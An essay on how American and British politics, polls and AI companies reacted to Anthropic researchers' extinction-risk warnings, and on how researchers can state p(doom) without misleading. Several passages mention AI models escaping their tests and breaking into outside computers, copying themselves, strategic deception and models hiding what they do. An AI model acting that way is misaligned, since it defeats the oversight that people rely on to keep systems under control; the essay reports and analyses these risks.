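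Cascades can start by accident, depending on which accounts happen to share a post first. That could explain why two resignations from the same company drew such different audiences, but the theory could explain almost any pattern of views. Views also don't measure endorsement, because many people who saw the post must have scrolled past or disagreed. Data from X could show whether views of Coxon's post were already soaring before Hubinger replied. If they were, the insider's confirmation can't have started the surge.

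Six warnings are too few to work out how much each cause contributed. A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim, and this one shows that readers don't always treat a 10% risk as reassuringly small. We can't use it to predict the response to the next p(doom), because an identical post by another researcher might get 1 million views.

### Polls before and after

In October 2025, before Coxon resigned, a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults found that 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Eight days after Coxon's post, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that 63% feared AI could do so. The ten-point difference may reflect the wording rather than a change in opinion, because thinking that something is likely is different from fearing that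 it could happen, and a change of wording can easily move a poll by that much.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a better comparison because it repeated a question from March. At the end of September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from six months earlier. So the summer's incidents and the September warnings barely affected this broad measure of opinion. But the question was about daily life, and people could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to harm their daily lives.

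In the same poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone with a p(doom) of either 1% or 90% could reasonably give that answer. More people were worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI doing so (33%), although Coxon and Hubinger had emphasized loss of control.

There is some evidence of a longer trend, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares a recent poll with one from 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). The rise among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing worry in the week of the warnings.

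About half of Americans already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, so the size of the post's audience is weak evidence of how many people changed their minds. The post may have mattered more by convincing politicians that voters cared.

### Proposals in Washington and London

Politicians reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". Sanders promised a bill with Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and arranged for Hinton to brief senators. Lichtenberg reports that in Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

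*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that by September 11, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Others promoted ideas they already had, such as Representative Ted Lieu's bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems.

A senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly to save staff the work of learning about it.

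The bill most likely to become law in 2026 was one that Cruz was negotiating with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), published by the news site Semafor, described the bill as already in the works when Coxon's post jolted lawmakers. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites Semafor but attributes the bill largely to Coxon's resignation. The timing supports Gold's account. On September 10, two days after the post, the senators were considering introducing the bill the following week, and three Senate offices could hardly have written it from scratch that quickly.

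The negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Cruz had wanted to stop states from regulating AI since before anyone had heard of Coxon. He had already tried and lost by 99 votes to 1, and the draft offered him another way to do it.

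The negotiators did not produce a bill in September, although The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) described Cruz as a co-sponsor of "the new bill". Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had raised objections on X the day after Coxon's post, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar said their committee would not act before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The post may have sped up the negotiations for a few weeks, but it didn't settle the disagreements.

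Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On October 7, Cantwell released a framework that would give the federal government a role in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

The House also had little time to act, with only four working days left before the election when Coxon's warning spread. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centers and showed no sign of pushing for broader AI regulation. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority.

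### How the companies replied

OpenAI responded the next day. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, published a plan to lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and to build global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The company also emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation. Lehane gave "a new chapter in AI capabilities" as the reason, rather than anyone's estimate of extinction risk. On the day of Coxon's post, OpenAI had told reporters that it was already training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

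Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. Three weeks later, at the White House, Amodei said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

Critics later used Anthropic's openness about the danger against the company. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The accusation is close to Coxon's, and the signers may well be right. But if researchers conclude that admitting to a high p(doom) hurts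 their employer, some will keep their estimates private.

### Promises and laws

On September 14, six days after Coxon's post, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. But on September 29 he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee at each company review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI.

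On October 4, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. By early November he was telling reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

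The approaching election and anxious voters explain Trump's change of tone better than a new belief about extinction does, since he had dismissed the idea two weeks before he signed the accord. If that is right, the warning affected him through its effect on the public, and his own estimate of the risk hardly mattered.

Within days of the resignation, LaCasse described two binding AI laws that California Governor Gavin Newsom had recently signed. One requires the state to designate independent organizations to assess new frontier models by January 2028, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Legislators must have been working on both well before Coxon's post, so neither can be credited to it.

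By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the draft that stalled in September, none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

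The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not have begun until about June 2028 even if Congress had passed it that day.

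## How researchers can state AI risk without misleading

Several critics of Hubinger's "over 10%" objected more to his giving a number at all than to its size. Shendruk (2026) writes in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the figure sounds scientific, as if Hubinger knew something that others don't. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Yet most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to publish a probability before they choose how to word it.

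### Should governments use p(doom)?

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, make the fullest case against basing policy on these probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that people can give probabilities for one-off events, and they don't object to companies or academics using such forecasts. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that it can't give one if it relies on a probability the forecaster can't explain.

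Insurers can justify their estimates with a reference class, a set of similar past events such as accidents among drivers in the same city. For extinction through AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit, even without a past catastrophe, from physics and thousands of small impacts. AI forecasters have no such theory and rely on judgment. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds after months of debate.

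Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring forecasters' track records can't show policymakers who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. On the Brier score, which averages squared errors, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. The two methods differ only for the one event in a hundred with a true probability below 1%, and the effect on the score is tiny compared with the variation due to luck on the other 99.

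The figure of a trillion assumes that the forecasters are given different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. A forecasting group could therefore test whether its members tend to exaggerate small risks, given enough time. But the test couldn't show that skill at forecasting other unlikely events carries over to extinction, so the argument about reference classes still holds.

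Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers help policymakers understand experts. They argue that experts express vague fears as numbers, which officials then interpret just as vaguely. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%.

### What happens without a number

They add that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimistic, which puts their own limit for optimism near 0.015%. That limit shows how hard it is to discuss the risk without some number in mind, though it isn't a forecast.

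The essay also rejects restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether such policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

A government's decisions about AI safety imply an estimate of p(doom), even if it refuses to make one. Suppose a safety measure would cost the United States $1 trillion and reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. If each of 340 million American lives is worth $10 million, a typical figure in US regulation, the measure's benefits exceed its cost once p(doom) is above about 0.3%. Officials who reject the measure because of its cost are acting as if the risk is lower than that, whether or not they have discussed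 it.

This calculation also supports the skeptics in one respect, because the answer depends as much on the "tenth" as on p(doom), and nobody has a tested way to estimate either. Another reader of the essay noticed a related problem. Forecasters can give the risk from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, but there is no obvious version of doing nothing about AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them.

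Narayanan and Kapoor would let forecasters keep publishing but want each forecast to come with a clear account of the evidence and method, so that officials can judge whether it justifies a policy. That is a sensible minimum, but they go too far in telling policymakers to ignore surveys of researchers altogether. A survey can show that many specialists are worried, even if it can't show that they are right.

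### Where the advice comes from

Experiments on AI messages support very little of the usual advice on stating risks. Most of it comes from other fields.

| Way of stating the risk | Where people have tried it | Tested on AI risk messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers instead of words | Investment advice, military decisions | No |
| Words with fixed ranges | Climate reports | No |
| Margins of error | Elections | No |
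| Frequencies and dot displays | Elections, transport | No |
| Conditional forecasts | Epidemics | No |
| Thresholds tied to an action | Asteroid warnings | No |
| An expert's percentage | AI | Yes, in small polls where it tended to lower readers' estimates |
| Incidents instead of famous people's warnings | AI | Yes, but only in focus groups |
| Danger together with possible remedies | AI | Yes, in one master's project |

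### Words against numbers

A word such as "unlikely" can convey advice as well as a probability. In two experiments with 859 people, participants imagined a financial adviser who told them that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it had about a 20% or 25% chance of doing so. They imagined following the forecast by not buying, and then learned what the stock had done. An adviser who had given a number had more credibility than one who had said "unlikely" if the stock rose, but less if it didn't. For forecasts of "likely" or 70–75%, the choice between words and numbers made no difference.

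This seems to happen because "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possible gain. Participants in the second experiment found numbers clearer about the probability and words clearer about what to do. If this carries over to AI, "extinction is unlikely" will sound like advice not to worry and "a 10% chance of extinction" will sound like a warning, although one researcher could honestly say both. If extinction doesn't happen, as even a researcher who puts the risk at 10% expects, a researcher who said "unlikely" will probably look wiser than one who said "10%".

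The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives words for probability fixed ranges to make them more precise. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences containing these words in 24 countries and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range next to the word brought readers' interpretations closer to the IPCC's meaning.

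A worse problem with using the IPCC's terms for AI is that they describe only probability, while people also choose words according to how bad the outcome would be. On the IPCC's scale, a 10% chance that everyone dies would count as "very unlikely", which sounds far too reassuring. A word without its number is therefore a poor way to report a small chance of an enormous loss.

Researchers can instead use words to describe the quality of the evidence, which the IPCC rates separately from likelihood, on a scale from "very low" to "very high" confidence. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and copying itself. Three raters judged whether each study measured the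 right thing, covered all of it, and applied outside the laboratory. A study marked insufficient on any of these was rated "speculative". A property with mostly cautionary marks was rated "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the results.

Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible and none highly plausible. Uuk and colleagues stress that these ratings aren't probabilities and don't mean that the risk is unlikely. The warning is necessary because "weakly plausible" sounds like "not very likely". "Some evidence, from flawed tests" would be harder to misread. The ratings can also go out of date quickly, since the studies covered AI systems released up to mid-2025.

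### What the International AI Safety Report does

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the risk of loss of control in words, though it uses numbers for some questions about AI's progress. It says expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad they would be.

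The report cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI research would speed up enough to fit six years of progress into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. Estimates rose to 18%, apparently among the superforecasters, on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The report also describes four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It calls all four plausible but gives no odds.

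This division is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because people will be able to check the forecasts of progress within a few years. But one of the report's stated purposes is to help institutions respond in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk, and a minister can't do that with "varies greatly". The report could have printed the spread of published estimates next to the words and noted how little evidence supports those estimates.

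### Ranges and confidence

A range shows that the forecaster is unsure, but it doesn't show why. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser suggest that forecasters also explain how good their evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate might change with new information.

Two estimates of about 3% can call for different responses. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached 3.1%, astronomers had good measurements and could expect a few more weeks of observation to settle the matter, so it made sense to wait. The median estimate among AI experts in the 2022 tournament was also 3%, but their evidence was poor, and the middle half of their estimates spanned a factor of almost 50. A few more weeks of observation would not have settled the question, and a government that waits for certainty about AI may act too late.

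The units of a range can affect how uncertain it seems. The University of Colorado's *How numbers can trick your brain* describes research in which about 200 adults estimated either a company's revenue or its profit after a fixed cost. Both were equally uncertain, but people gave much wider ranges for revenue because the numbers were larger. By the same logic, AGI "in 24 to 36 months" might sound less certain than "in two to three years".

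### Frequencies and pictures

Forecasters can also turn a probability into a count, such as 73 out of 100 possible outcomes, and draw each outcome as a dot. Earlier research cited in *Swaying the Public*, by Yang, Cai and colleagues, found that such displays usually help readers at least as much as ordinary probability graphs do. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the team showed 1,327 people its own forecasts of the races for state governor, using four kinds of display. The displays made people more emotional, raised their trust in the forecasts and slightly increased their intention to participate in the election.

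Dots can mislead readers about AI risk. In the team's preliminary interviews, 12 of 13 people mistook parts of a display, such as a dot, for something real, like a vote or a district. A reader who sees 10 red dots among 100 could easily conclude that AI might kill 10% of humanity, when the forecast is a 10% chance that it kills everyone. Any such picture would need a label saying that each dot represents a possible future for the whole world.

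A plain sentence may work as well as a graphic. In a study by Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, *In Dice We Trust* (2024), 498 people each followed ten simulated elections and repeatedly chose which forecasting website to use. By the last election of the first experiment, 44% were choosing a written summary, 37% a dot display and 18% a display of ranges. In a direct comparison, 56% chose the summary and 44% the dots. These choices show which display people trusted, not how well they understood it. Trust also rose after a forecast had been right, but a forecast of extinction can't gain trust this way because nobody would be left to see that it was right.

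The evidence on displaying ranges is mixed. A display of ranges fared worse than the alternatives in the 2024 experiments, but a similar one in the 2022 study had the strongest effects on nearly every measure, including trust. Researchers therefore have little reason to commission an elaborate graphic. Election experiments give better support for printing two kinds of number together, because readers who see only a candidate's chance of winning tend to overestimate the candidate's lead. AI researchers have no comparable margin to print next to p(doom), but they could print test results instead.

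### Five ways to rewrite "over 10%"

Hubinger wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Some news coverage almost immediately dropped parts of this statement. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) changed "more than 10%" to "10%" in its headline. The headline also omits two points from the article's summary, that current risks are low and that the estimate applies "without proper safeguards". 钛媒体, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* that Hubinger was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI repeatedly improves itself, not about today's models. Shendruk quoted "within the next decade" correctly but then restated it as "by 2030", which is less than half that time.

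The versions below repair some of these losses. They are illustrations, and any number other than "more than 10" is made up.

> AI is unlikely to kill everyone by September 2036, but I put the chance at 10–30%. My evidence is weak, and other experts' estimates run from near zero to 99%.

This statement has a fixed date and an upper limit, whereas "over 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. It also shows how much experts disagree, but not what would raise or lower the risk. The most likely response is complacency, partly because "unlikely" sounds reassuring and partly because a developer can point to the experts whose estimates are near zero.

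> If 100 worlds were at the point ours has reached, I would expect AI to kill everyone in more than 10 of them by September 2036.

Stating the risk as a number of worlds out of 100 shows readers that everyone dies in some worlds and that most worlds survive. But it suggests a reference class that doesn't exist, which makes a guess look like a statistic. This wording may alarm people into action, but it could also make them fatalistic, since it describes our future as though chance had already decided it.

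> If companies build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, I think there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036. If they wait, the chance is 2%.

Someone who gave these two figures and thought companies equally likely to wait or not would have a p(doom) of 11%. So would someone who gave 12% and 10%, even though they would think waiting achieves almost nothing. "Over 10%" doesn't show that difference, which matters more to a legislator than the total. The conditional version leaves out how likely companies are to wait and whether anyone could make them. It seems the most likely of the five to mobilize people, although a company that trusts its own alignment team more than its rivals' could take it as a reason to get there first.

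> If an AI system copies itself to outside computers without permission, leading developers should stop training more capable systems until independent reviewers have found out why it did so.

People who disagree about p(doom) could all sign a statement that sets a threshold for action, but such a statement doesn't estimate the danger. People may also assume that anything below the threshold is safe and become complacent until it is crossed. That could be too late, because the worst incidents may be impossible to detect or recover from, as Uuk and colleagues warn. They also argue that responsible researchers can't test the most dangerous abilities realistically, so a rule that requires strong evidence before anyone acts might never lead to action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that dangerous abilities may combine in ways nobody yet understands, which makes it hard to know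 when a system has crossed a threshold.

> This summer, AI models from two companies escaped from their tests and got into other organizations' computers. My company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Readers can check the break-ins against the companies' admissions, and the last sentence comes from someone in a position to know. In the focus groups in July and August, an incident of this kind seemed to persuade people more than quotations from company leaders did. But a break-in is a long way from extinction, and the statement doesn't address that gap, so readers have to judge it for themselves. They may demand only better computer security.

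Researchers who publish measurements also need to choose them carefully. A count of incidents can rise because companies report more of them, or fall because models have learned to hide what they do. A test can also be too easy to be informative. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The question defines intelligence by performance on graduate exams, so Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it is of little use to policymakers.

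The conditional version is probably the best replacement when a researcher has room for only one or two sentences. It keeps the number and makes clear that the risk depends on what people do. As Maxwell's headline shows, the condition needs to be in the same sentence as the number, though an editor may still cut it.

### Can it be right to shade an estimate?

Since these formats may produce different responses, a researcher might be tempted to change the estimate itself. Someone who believes the risk is 10% could publish 30% to get a law passed, or 3% to avoid encouraging a race.

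The argument for doing so is that when a forecast affects whether everyone lives or dies, publishing it has consequences, and a small lie seems justified if it makes the world safer. Some critics already judge forecasts by their effects. Gold cites the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who considers it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear with claims like Hubinger's. Forecasters also can't avoid influencing people. Nicholas Reinholtz, who worked on the revenue and profit experiments, told the University of Colorado that it is very hard to present numbers "without shaping how people interpret them".

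The strongest argument against lying about AI risk to influence policy is that nobody can predict the effects well enough for it to be useful. Quoting experts' 5% estimate of AI doom seems to have lowered some people's own estimates, and Vance read a story about the dangers of racing and still worried about letting China get ahead. A researcher who inflates an estimate to slow AI down could speed it up. Lying would be wrong even if its effects were predictable, because it takes a decision away from the people whose lives are at stake. Officials also can't explain a policy honestly to the public if the researcher has given them a false reason for it.

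Researchers have to choose some format for a probability, but Reinholtz's point doesn't justify lying about the number. A researcher who believes the risk is 10% can truthfully write "10%" or "one in ten", but not "30%".

A researcher can manipulate readers with accurate statements by choosing formats for their effect, for example by giving voters the comparison with a doomed plane and investors the word "unlikely". A good test is whether the researcher would be comfortable if each audience saw what the other had received. A researcher who wants to be understood will pick the format that brings readers' beliefs closest to the researcher's own, including about the date, the event and the weakness of the evidence. The researcher can check this fairly easily by asking a few dozen people to read the statement and then write down what might happen, by when, and how likely it is.

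A technique that Yang and colleagues tried on election forecasts is harder to judge. Some research suggests that people push probabilities toward 0 or 100% in their minds, treating a 71% chance of winning as a sure thing. The team measured each probability's distance from 50% in standard deviations and adjusted the display to cancel the exaggeration. If readers of AI forecasts stretched that distance by 30%, a 10% risk would feel like 5%, and a forecaster would have to publish 16% to make it feel like 10%.

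A forecaster who raises a probability so that readers will understand the risk is publishing a false number. Readers who take it at face value, such as other forecasters, would end up with the wrong estimate. The adjustment could even be in the wrong direction. People in the Senate experiment who saw an 87% chance answered 70%, which is closer to even, so readers might already take 10% as higher than it is. A forecaster who worries that 10% will feel too small can publish 10% and explain what it means.

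Withholding an estimate is easier to defend than falsifying it. Few people would blame a researcher for keeping quiet about exactly how close a company is to automating its own research, since rivals could use the information. A p(doom) is much less useful to rivals, and silence about it can mislead the public if the people who keep quiet aren't typical. If half of a company's researchers put the risk at 2% and half at 20%, the average is 11%, but outsiders will hear only the 2% estimates if those at 20% stay silent to protect their employer.

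Researchers who have a good reason to withhold information can say that they are withholding it and why. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's review, outsiders at least knew that something was missing and what reason the company gave.
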